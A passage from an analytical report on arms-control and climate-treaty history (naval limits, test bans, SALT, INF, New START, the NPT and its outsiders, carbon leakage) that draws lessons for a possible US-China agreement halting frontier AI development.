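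In February 1938, Britain, France and the United States asked Japan whether reports that it was building 46,000-ton battleships were true, Time magazine reported. Japan refused to disclose its plans. In *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, the American Secretary of State, Cordell Hull (1938), admitted that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach of the limits and thought that using Article 25 was open to serious objection. A few days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he suggested telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left no alternative but to accept the reports. An escalator clause for AI would need a similar rule for outsiders who keep their training runs secret.

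The reports were correct except that their figures were too low. In November 1937 Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato, which had 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons.

The three parties took until 30 June 1938 to agree on a response to ships that Japan had never admitted to building. The Americans wanted no upper limit, while the British wanted a low one. They settled on 45,000 tons. The First Lord, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was higher than Britain wished but the lowest figure everyone would accept, according to Hansard (1938). He added that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present and hoped that other European navies would do the same. France had said in April that it would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Germany accepted the new limit on the same day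 as the three parties, and the Soviet Union did so a week later. Italy acceded in December, bringing the number of navies under the higher limit to six, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938).

### What the uncertainty cost

Designers had to choose guns and armour before they knew which limits would apply. Britain needed new battleships urgently, and redesigning the King George V class for 15-inch guns would have delayed the ships by about 18 months. Britain kept the 14-inch guns even after the limit rose, although Italy was building ships with 15-inch guns.

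The United States had time to wait. It designed the North Carolina class so that 16-inch guns could replace the original 14-inch ones, and it made the change after Japan's refusal. But the ships' armour was designed to resist 14-inch shells, so they were poorly protected against guns like their own. The next class, the South Dakota, had 16-inch guns and armour designed to resist 16-inch shells within 35,000 tons, but its hull was short and cramped. Only the Iowa class, ordered in 1939, used the full 45,000 tons. The right to escalate was therefore less useful to a country that needed its ships at once than to one that could postpone or redesign them.

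### How Japan differed from a state that never joined

Historians generally credit the Washington Treaty with ending an expensive battleship race, but they blame the treaty system for pushing competition into other ships and for depending on the consent of powers that wanted to change it. Davis thought the Washington Treaty had failed because it was too rigid, and that the looser treaty of 1936 might last longer. The 1936 treaty lasted until war broke out in September 1939. Its flexibility kept the remaining powers under a common, though higher, limit, but it did not restrain Japan.

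Germany was at first a true outsider. Its Deutschland class disturbed the balance, but the Washington Treaty remained in force and the three largest navies kept to their pause in capital ship construction. Japan's departure did more damage because the other limits depended on its participation. Britain and the United States had accepted limits of 525,000 tons each on the understanding that Japan would be limited to 315,000, and neither would keep to its own limit without that promise.

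Japan also left with advantages that few outsiders had. The treaty had let it keep ten capital ships totaling about 300,000 tons, and it had the yards and designers to build larger ones. The two-year notice period gave it time to prepare designs before the limits ended, but also gave the other parties warning. Under the notification rules it had received the dimensions of their new ships, and it stopped supplying its own once the treaty no longer bound it.

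The other parties could not quickly undo the effects of some of their restraint either. In Article XIX the United States and Britain had promised not to build new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines and Hong Kong. By 1936 the State Department believed that the wider bargain behind this promise had not survived, and the United States rejected a British proposal to renew the promise. By then Japan's rivals had built no new bases there for fourteen years. A state that had never joined might also have gained from this restraint, but Japan had negotiated for it and kept the benefit when it left.

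## What did third states do while Washington and Moscow limited their arms?

The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are the closest precedents for a US-China deal on AI, because two countries could cover nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons during the Cold War, whereas the naval treaties needed five signatories to cover most of the world's battleships. Britain, France and China had much smaller nuclear forces, and the US-Soviet limits on missiles never applied to them.

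### The 1963 test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. According to the US National Archives, it banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water from that October. Underground tests remained legal. The online history *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that France and China both refused the three governments' invitation to join. France wanted nuclear disarmament first. China, a year away from its first test, called the treaty a fraud that protected the others' monopoly.

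Two clauses of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty dealt with outsiders. Article I forbade the parties from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a banned test anywhere, which made it an early rule against assisting other states' tests. Article IV let a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and American negotiators wanted that exit largely because China might test a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy also offered France technical help that might have made atmospheric tests unnecessary, but Charles de Gaulle declined. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites, but the United States did not do so, and China carried out its first test in October 1964.

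The yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* give these totals, in which the atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests:

| Country | Atmospheric, to 1963 | Atmospheric, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 46 | 155 |
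| China | 0 | 23 | 22 |

Public fear of radioactive fallout had been a major reason for the treaty, which largely succeeded in reducing it. The two superpowers had carried out 117 atmospheric tests in 1962 alone, while the two holdouts averaged about four a year from 1964 to 1980. Some of the holdouts' tests were large, but China's 23 atmospheric tests had a combined yield of 21.9 megatons, according to *Total Nuclear Testing Yields*, compared with 247 megatons for the Soviet Union's.

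The treaty did little to slow weapons development, because the parties moved their tests underground. According to the Nuclear Museum, the State Department conceded that the treaty "did not have much practical effect" on that development. This helps explain why the parties tolerated the holdouts, since France and China were learning little that the parties could not learn underground.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty probably caused very little leakage either. France and China had decided to build nuclear weapons before it was signed and would have needed tests in any case. France moved from underground to atmospheric testing in 1966 because it was losing its sites in newly independent Algeria.

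Both holdouts, France and China, eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and the next year France announced that it would move its tests underground. In December 1974 the court ruled that France's public statements were legally binding, so France had accepted a duty much like the treaty's without signing it. China carried out its last atmospheric test in October 1980.

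### Allied submarines in SALT I

The superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of land-based launchers for five years. It also allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union up to 62 with 950. Britain and France, both American allies in NATO, also had missile submarines.

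In a unilateral statement on 17 May 1972, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 submarines with 800 launchers for the United States and its allies together. The United States accounted for 41 of the submarines and 656 of the launchers, which left nine submarines and 144 launchers for the allies. Those numbers fit the four British submarines and the five that France planned, each with 16 missiles. If the allies built more submarines than they already had or were building, the Soviet Union claimed the right to a corresponding increase.

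Semenov was in effect claiming an escalator clause that the United States had not agreed to. The American negotiator replied that his government did not accept the argument, and the two men repeated their positions on the day of signing. The disagreement had no practical effect, because Britain and France had only eight such submarines in service when the five years ended in October 1977.

Moscow saw the British and French missiles as part of the force facing it, while Washington would not accept limits meant to offset forces it did not command. The same dispute could arise over AI if China insisted on counting a British or French laboratory as part of the American side.

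### Rules against helping outsiders

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the superpowers signed on the same day, limited defences against long-range missiles. Each party could have two sites with 100 interceptors each, later reduced to one site. Article IX barred both parties from transferring such systems or their components to other states, or deploying them abroad. The State Department (1972) explained to President Nixon that the ban included technical descriptions and blueprints specially prepared for building them. The naval treaties had no comparable ban on transferring drawings.

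The American delegation said that Article IX of the ABM Treaty set no precedent for offensive weapons, where transfers were "a far more complex issue". The United States was already supplying Britain with Polaris submarine missiles. The *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still had one article on circumvention and another on transfers. By late 1977, European governments feared that an agreement would stop them from getting American cruise missile technology, according to the Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II*.

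The SALT II treaty of 1979 dropped the article on transfers. Article XII only barred each party from circumventing the treaty "through any other state or states, or in any other manner". Washington told its NATO allies that this clause would not affect existing cooperation or prevent help with modernisation, and in 1980 it agreed to sell Britain the newer Trident missile. SALT II never entered into force, although both sides largely observed its limits until 1986.

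The 1991 START I treaty finally banned transfers of strategic offensive arms to third states, but its *Agreed Statements* exempted "any patterns of cooperation" that existed at signature, so Britain still received its Trident missiles. The superpowers had accepted a strict ban on transferring missile defences, which neither was supplying to anyone, but they exempted the one large supply relationship in offensive missiles. An AI agreement that banned chip sales would have to deal with many more existing supply relationships.

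The ABM Treaty also helped outsiders, although neither party transferred anything to them. A dense Soviet or American missile defence could have made the small British, French and Chinese missile forces almost useless. Because the treaty allowed at most 100 interceptors around Moscow, even a small force could expect to get some missiles through, though Britain still spent about £1 billion improving its chances.

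When the United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, it cited other states and groups that had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and the spread of long-range missiles. North Korea had fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998. The Bush administration also considered the treaty a relic of the Cold War, so it might have left anyway. But a country with a few missiles could matter under the ABM Treaty in a way that it could not under SALT's limits on offensive weapons, because the ABM Treaty limited the defences that might have stopped those missiles.

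### The missiles that China built

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. The parties had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty did not bind China, which remained free to build the same types. According to the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military, China had roughly 100 medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles in 2010 and about 1,800 in 2024. In April 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a party.

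Russia disliked being bound by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty while its neighbours were not. In 2007 Vladimir Putin said that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty unless other countries joined. Russia and the United States issued a joint appeal at the United Nations for them to do so, but none did.

The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019. Its formal reason was that Russia had violated the treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729, that it said could fly more than 500 kilometres. Washington had first publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Its NATO allies supported the accusation and Russia denied it. But Donald Trump also mentioned China when he announced that he intended to withdraw. A day after the treaty ended, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place intermediate-range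 missiles in Asia.

The timing supports the official reason. China's force had been growing for two decades while the United States stayed in the treaty, whereas the Russian missile gave Washington legal grounds to leave and the support of its allies. China may better explain why Washington made so little effort to save the treaty. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser when the withdrawal was announced, had argued in 2011 that the United States should leave unless countries such as China joined. The two causes are hard to separate, since Russia's resentment of neighbours not bound by the treaty might have contributed to its decision to build the missile.

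China would probably have built its missiles without the treaty. It tested the DF-21, the first of its modern medium-range missiles, in 1985, before the treaty existed. It wanted such weapons to threaten Taiwan and to keep American ships and bases in the western Pacific at risk, and it would have had both aims anyway. The treaty also eliminated Soviet missiles that could reach China, which should have reduced China's need for its own.

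If so, there was little capability leakage, even though China ended up far ahead in the class of weapon the parties had given up. The treaty may have made China's missiles more valuable, because the United States could not respond with the same kind. But the treaty did not stop the United States from launching missiles of similar range from ships and aircraft. Without those alternatives, it would probably have objected to China's missile buildup much sooner.

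### New START and the demand to include China

New START, which entered into force in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia each 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. When they negotiated it, the United States had about 5,100 warheads in its stockpile and China had an estimated 240. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) puts the American stockpile at 3,748 in September 2023, the latest official count. Lewis cites official American estimates of about 4,600 warheads for Russia and more than 600 for China, and expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. The ratio of American to Chinese warheads has therefore fallen from about 21 to one to about six to one.

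The first Trump administration tried to bring China into negotiations in 2020 and failed. Joe Biden and Putin then extended New START by five years, to 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits informally for another year. Trump initially called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied.

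The day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control was "impossible" without China, according to Kimball's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026). China refused to negotiate "at this stage". Its disarmament ambassador said that the United States and Russia had to make cuts first and urged Washington to accept the Russian offer, Liang reported. Russia suggested including Britain and France, according to eNCA's *US urges new three-way nuclear deal with Russia and China* (2026). Semenov had similarly wanted to count British and French submarines in 1972.

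China's growth was only part of the American case against the old limits. *Trump says new nuclear treaty needed to replace New START* (Sasipornkarn, 2026) reported that Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and said it was "being grossly violated". American officials also objected that it left out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, and the former White House official Thomas Wright told RFE/RL that what remained was a "zombie extension" without inspections. In January Trump had even said he would make a deal with Russia without China. A quarrel between the treaty's own parties had therefore already badly damaged it when Washington declined to continue it because of China.

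No binding agreement has replaced New START. Russia says it will stay within the old limits as long as the United States does. Trump said in October that he was negotiating with Russia and China and that China could match the American arsenal in five years, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). But Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found in December that there were still no negotiations with either country.

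At their summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it has no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The United States, China and Russia already belong to a similar dialogue with Britain and France, which has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010, according to Arms Control Today.

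A three-way treaty with a common limit would also fail to give every member parity with the rest. Two countries with the same limit each face a force no larger than their own, but with three, each could face twice its own force if the other two acted together. This is the American worry about "two nuclear peers", which Rubio raised in an essay after the treaty expired, according to RFE/RL.

Lewis proposes a way to postpone that problem. Each of the three presidents would pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers as long as the others did. The latest figures he gives are 659 for the United States, 540 for Russia and about 492 for China, so nobody would have to dismantle anything. The countries could count most of the launchers by satellite, and China would not have to admit inspectors. Lewis acknowledges that China could still approach parity in warheads, because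 the pledge would limit only the missiles and bombers that carry them. China would also have to say how it counts its empty silos. Filling them all would bring its total to about 642.

### How far ahead the parties needed to be

A large lead over outsiders generally made bilateral limits easier to accept. The Soviet Union could sign SALT I without counting British and French submarines because it was allowed 950 submarine launchers, against 144 for Britain and France. By 2026 American officials found the growth of China's nuclear arsenal intolerable, although its entire stockpile was still less than half of what New START let each party deploy. They were reacting mainly to the size they expected it to reach in several years. A ten-year treaty needs a lead that will still be adequate when the treaty expires, so a fast-growing outsider can make it unattractive long before catching up.

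How large a lead the parties needed over third states also depended on what they had given up. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years even though the parties had no lead over China in the banned missiles, because they had substitutes. Under the ABM Treaty, even a small foreign missile force was enough to become a reason for leaving. Substitutes would be harder to find under a halt in frontier AI if an outsider's more capable model could do things that no existing system could. However, there are only a few cases to draw on, and Russia's conduct damaged INF and New START at least as much as China's growth did.

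How quickly an outsider could catch up also matters. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories could give them legal grounds to end an AI agreement. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention sometimes allows a party to end a treaty over a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke also imagines a state that was far behind acquiring enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that parties be able to withdraw on four months' notice. SALT I and the ABM Treaty required six. No outsider could have built a fleet of missile submarines in six months, but one that already had the chips might have a frontier data centre running before a party was free to respond.

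## How far did the non-proliferation regime contain the states outside it?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them then, and nine have them now. People usually give much of the credit to the non-proliferation regime, which consists of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the inspections, export controls and sanctions that grew up around it.

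Kennedy's figure was a warning, so judging the regime against it overstates the regime's success. Intelligence analyses during his presidency were "relatively sanguine" about the spread of nuclear weapons, according to *Stopping the Bomb*, a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller reviewed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019). Membership is a clearer measure of how well the regime worked. The treaty had 64 members in 1970 and 188 by 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Five members of the United Nations are outside it today. Four of them, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, have nuclear weapons, and the fifth is South Sudan. The regime worked mainly by bringing potential outsiders in, and it had much less success with states that refused to join or left.

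### How the treaty treats outsiders

Ireland had called for a treaty since the 1950s, and the United States and the Soviet Union began drafting the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the mid-1960s (Gibbons, 2021). When the UN General Assembly voted on it in 1968, four countries opposed it and 21 abstained. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, lists France, India, Brazil and Argentina among those that abstained.

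Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. France and China could therefore join in 1992 without giving up their warheads, whereas India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by disarming. Changing the date would require an amendment approved by a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board. The cut-off meant that no state could gain recognition by rushing to test, but it also left no way to recognise an outsider that had already tested.

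Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India and Pakistan still count as non-nuclear-weapon states, and the five may not help with their bombs. The United States could keep supplying Britain with missiles because Britain is one of the five. Parties without nuclear weapons promise in Article II not to make or acquire them, but neither article forbids these parties to help a state outside the treaty do so.

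Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to make it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards, meaning the IAEA's accounting and inspections. These safeguards follow the material and do not extend to the rest of the buyer's nuclear industry. A member without nuclear weapons, however, has to accept them on all its peaceful nuclear material. An outsider could buy a safeguarded reactor and run a secret plant beside it, so in this respect it got easier terms than a member.

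The Non-Proliferation Treaty's main reward for joining is in Article IV, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises parties "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Some designs for AI agreements borrow this idea. But states that could buy reactors anyway had less reason to join, and the main suppliers did not agree until 1992 to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material.

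### Collusion between the superpowers

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the regime was a joint effort by the two superpowers to restrain third states. If one superpower had let its allies acquire nuclear weapons, the other would have done the same. Neither would have gained much, and both would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed protection, as France's quarrels with NATO and China's with Moscow had already shown. Both were therefore better off preventing all other states from acquiring the weapons.

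In Coe and Vaynman's model, enforcement is practical only if few states need it. Most states would willingly give up nuclear weapons if they could trust their neighbours to do the same. A few want the weapons whatever others do, and the superpowers have to coerce them. If the superpowers succeed, the other states have less reason to fear that their neighbours will arm. Both superpowers have to take part, because a state under pressure from one could otherwise turn to the other for help.

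The evidence comes from the treaty negotiations and from a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. Coe adds, in the reviews by Saunders and colleagues, that after the mid-1960s the United States opposed proliferation by every state, including some it only suspected of being interested. Kennedy had worried that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for help with nuclear weapons. A committee advising President Johnson on proliferation recognised that American efforts would need Soviet cooperation.

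The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with allies was the main cause. In his contribution to Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, he argues that the superpowers wanted stability in Europe once each could destroy the other, and that Moscow cared most about West Germany. A Soviet diplomat said the same in the late 1960s, adding that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested in 1974, West Germany was already committed to the treaty and the Soviet Union did not criticise the test, which fits poorly with the theory that the superpowers consistently enforced non-proliferation together.

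Another explanation is that American protection meant allies did not need their own bombs. The historian Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum, accepts that such guarantees mattered but asks how much of the effect in West Germany and South Korea came from the American troops stationed there. A third possibility is that few states wanted the weapons at all. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) quotes a Brazilian navy minister who called building a bomb "stupid" because Brazil had no threats. Yet his navy was secretly developing uranium enrichment, officially for submarine fuel, so a state with little interest in a bomb could still want the technology.

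Coe and Vaynman's theory can accommodate much of this, since it also needs most states to comply willingly. Unlike the others, it predicts that restraint would break down if the great powers stopped enforcing it together. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief from January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the cooperation the regime depended on. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) also expect American non-proliferation policy to become less effective, partly because of domestic political polarisation. A US-China agreement on AI would likewise require each party to restrain its own friends as well as the other's.

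### India's test and the suppliers' response

The four nuclear-armed outsiders took different routes, but all of them had foreign help.

| State | Position on the NPT | Important foreign help | First test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Reactor and plutonium plant from France | None declared |
| India | Never joined | Reactor from Canada, heavy water from the United States | 1974 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | Centrifuge designs stolen in Europe, aid from China | 1998 |
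| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Soviet research reactor and training, later Pakistani centrifuges | 2006 |

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s with no safeguards beyond a promise of peaceful use. India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Canada suspended its nuclear supplies to the country. In 1975 seven supplier countries began meeting in London to agree on common export rules, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it had not joined the NPT, so the group could restrain a supplier that the treaty did not bind. That may be its most useful lesson for other agreements.

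American policy was less strict than the group's rules suggested. Jayita Sarkar, a historian who contributed to the Saunders reviews, points out that President Carter issued waivers to keep supplying India with fuel after a 1978 law restricted such exports. After India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, the United States imposed new sanctions on them but waived nearly all of these by the end of the year.

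In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must place all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, some of them still under construction, under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on nuclear testing. The other eight reactors and all its military plants remained outside safeguards. India badly needed the deal because a uranium shortage had left its reactors running at about half their capacity.

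Supporters of India's 2008 waiver said it brought a responsible democracy partly inside the rules. Critics answered that it gave a holdout the benefits of membership while letting it keep its bombs, and that imported fuel would free Indian uranium for making more. Outside estimates put India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads around 2008 and about 180 in 2025. Pakistan's arsenal grew just as fast without a waiver, however, so imported uranium was probably not the main cause of India's growth. No member has left the NPT since 2008 to seek similar terms. But the waiver made the rules harder to defend. China soon agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, claiming that an agreement made before it joined the suppliers' group allowed the sale.

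### Pakistan and the Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistani buyers then ordered many of the parts from European firms. The export lists covered specially designed equipment but omitted many valves, pumps and power supplies with ordinary industrial uses.

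The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment plant. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December changed US priorities. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said that the United States still objected to the programme but would "set that aside for the time being", as Maddux and Macdonald record. Military aid resumed in the 1980s while Pakistan worked on the bomb.

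Khan's network then sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig dates these transfers to between 1987 and 2002 in *Exporting the Bomb*. He rejects the common description of Khan as a rogue. According to Litwak's event report for the Wilson Center, Kroenig argued that the Pakistani government acquiesced in and supported Khan's activities, and that senior officials hoped to harm the United States strategically while the two countries were estranged.

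Pakistan, which the regime failed to stop, had thus become a supplier to others. Article I of the NPT did not apply to Pakistan, but the Khan network also relied on workshops and middlemen in countries that had joined the treaty, including Malaysia, South Africa and Switzerland. In October 2003 American and allied officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered all states, including those outside the NPT, to control exports that could help private groups obtain nuclear weapons. The Council can bind states that refuse a treaty if none of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution.

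### Israel's undeclared arsenal

France helped Israel build a reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona in the late 1950s and the 1960s. American presidents pressed Israel to accept visits to the site and to join the NPT, but did not make the sale of F-4 fighter aircraft depend on signing. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or declare its weapons and the United States would stop pressing it to give them up.

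Miller and Or Rabinowitz, in an article that Maddux and Macdonald discuss, see this as a way of continuing non-proliferation policy, because a hidden arsenal puts less pressure on neighbours to respond than an open test would. Nuti replies that strategic interests came first. No Arab state has built a bomb, which fits Miller and Rabinowitz's view. But Iraq and Libya both tried, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, so secrecy alone did not keep the region free of other arsenals.

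The United States could tolerate Israel's nuclear weapons because they did not threaten it, but this also required American silence about evidence of further breaches. Sarkar cites the muted public response to a suspected nuclear test in the Indian Ocean in 1979, allegedly carried out by South Africa with Israeli help. If a close American ally pursued frontier AI during a pause, Washington might again be tempted to ignore it, and China would be unlikely to regard that as harmless.

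### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, encouraged by the Soviet Union, which had offered it power reactors. It did not accept inspections until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it needed to wait only one more day for the withdrawal to take effect. It tested a weapon in October 2006.

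Article X of the NPT lets a party leave on much the same terms as the 1963 test ban, except that the party must also notify the UN Security Council and state its reasons. The article sets no penalty and does not require the departing state to close or return anything it acquired as a member. North Korea had built its plutonium reactor itself, based on a British design whose details were public, so a duty to return imports would not have been enough. Inspections still gave other governments early warning and a decade to act, and a 1994 deal with the United States froze the reactor for about eight years.

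### What sanctions and outside help changed

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, studied a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a data set of American sanctions, and the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing them into law, sanctions had deterred states from starting weapons programmes but had failed to stop programmes already under way. States that depend on the United States for trade or protection tend not to start because they have the most to lose, so those that do start are mostly isolated states with little to lose, and sanctions against them usually fail.

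This selection effect explains why sanctions have a poor record against programmes that have already started. Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, notes in the reviews by Saunders and colleagues that sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 such cases in Miller's later book. Miller argues that South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they had begun before the laws existed and had not expected to be punished. The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) quotes Miller as saying that India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all moved towards a bomb after China's 1964 test, and that American efforts helped to stop all of them except India.

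It is hard to be sure that sanctions caused the change, because the NPT entered into force in 1970 and the suppliers' group formed in 1975, just before the laws that Miller credits. Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty explains part of it. The threat of sanctions also depends on sparing states that comply. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned in 2019 that the United States had repeatedly punished adversaries, including Iran and Libya, even after they took steps to limit their programmes.

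In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) analysed new data on sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defines as help with designing or building a weapon, transfers of weapons-grade material, or help building plants that can make it. He found that states that could produce nuclear weapons more easily, because of either foreign assistance or their own industry, were more likely to do so. Some of the causation could run the other way, since governments determined to get a bomb look hardest for help.

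Kroenig's main historical cases point to a weakness in any no-assistance rule, which is that it does not bind suppliers outside it. France helped Israel's nuclear program, the Soviet Union helped China's, China helped Pakistan's, and Pakistan helped those of Iran, Libya and North Korea. The French and Soviet help began before the NPT existed, and neither China in the 1980s nor Pakistan was a party to it. Kroenig finds that countries are more likely to give such help when it constrains an enemy and does not threaten their own security. An agreement that binds only the two leading states leaves other capable states free to help for the same reasons.

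Researchers disagree about whether civilian help of the kind Article IV promises also spreads weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig cite Fuhrmann's finding that peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements can raise the risk of proliferation. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, takes the opposite view of energy programmes. Reactors train engineers who could work on a bomb, but a country that relies on imported fuel also has more to lose if others catch it trying to build one.

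### How long the controls delayed a bomb

Dates alone cannot show how long the regime's controls delayed a weapons programme, because technical failures and political decisions also caused delays. In 1978 France, under American pressure, abandoned a contract to build Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. Pakistan did not start its first reactor for making weapons plutonium until 1998, but its centrifuges had produced enough enriched uranium for a bomb by about the mid-1980s. The controls held up the plutonium route for roughly twenty years but probably delayed Pakistan's first bomb by much less.

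Countries with less industrial skill took longer even with help. Iran obtained centrifuge designs in 1987 and announced its first enrichment in a linked group of centrifuges in 2006. Libya began buying from Khan's network in the 1990s and had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003. The controls caused at most this much delay. Julia Macdonald, another contributor to the Saunders reviews, notes that by some accounts the suppliers' group had little effect on proliferation until the 1990s, when it extended its rules to equipment with ordinary industrial uses. By then the older technology was easier to get. In a 2024 study, Kaplow gives this easier access as one reason to suspect that the causes of proliferation have changed since 1945.

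### Why the record may not carry over to AI

Nuclear material is scarce, and inspectors can weigh it. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. Producing that much takes a reactor or an enrichment plant, and stealing it leaves the holder with less than its records show. AI chips are also physical objects that suppliers can count, but a trained model is a file that an outsider can copy without removing the original.

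The NPT also did not stop the leading nuclear powers from expanding their arsenals. On disarmament, it obliges its parties only to negotiate in good faith, and both superpowers added long-range warheads in the decade after it entered into force. The nine nuclear states therefore provide little evidence about capability leakage when the leaders restrain themselves. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have roughly 500 warheads among them by outside estimates, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand. A first bomb could transform a country's relations with its neighbours and still leave it far behind the leaders.

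Supplier controls that delayed a nuclear programme by five years could leave the world's balance of power much as it was. Under an AI freeze, however, an outsider that caught up could keep going and pass the leaders. Scher and colleagues expect the next developer to catch up a couple of years into a US-China halt. Adding five years would more than triple that time, but the developer would still catch up eventually.

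## How much carbon leakage have partial climate agreements caused?

Economists have spent three decades studying whether emission cuts in some countries raise emissions in others, so there are many measurements of leakage from climate policy and almost none from the arms agreements. Computer models typically predict leakage rates of 5 to 25 per cent. Studies of what actually happened found some leakage under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and little under the European Union's carbon market, at least while carbon prices were low.

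Both schemes were partial. The Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions limits for 37 industrialised countries and the EU. China and India joined without limits, so they were outsiders for the purpose of measuring leakage. The United States never ratified the protocol, arguing that it would disadvantage American companies while developing countries did too little.

### Three channels

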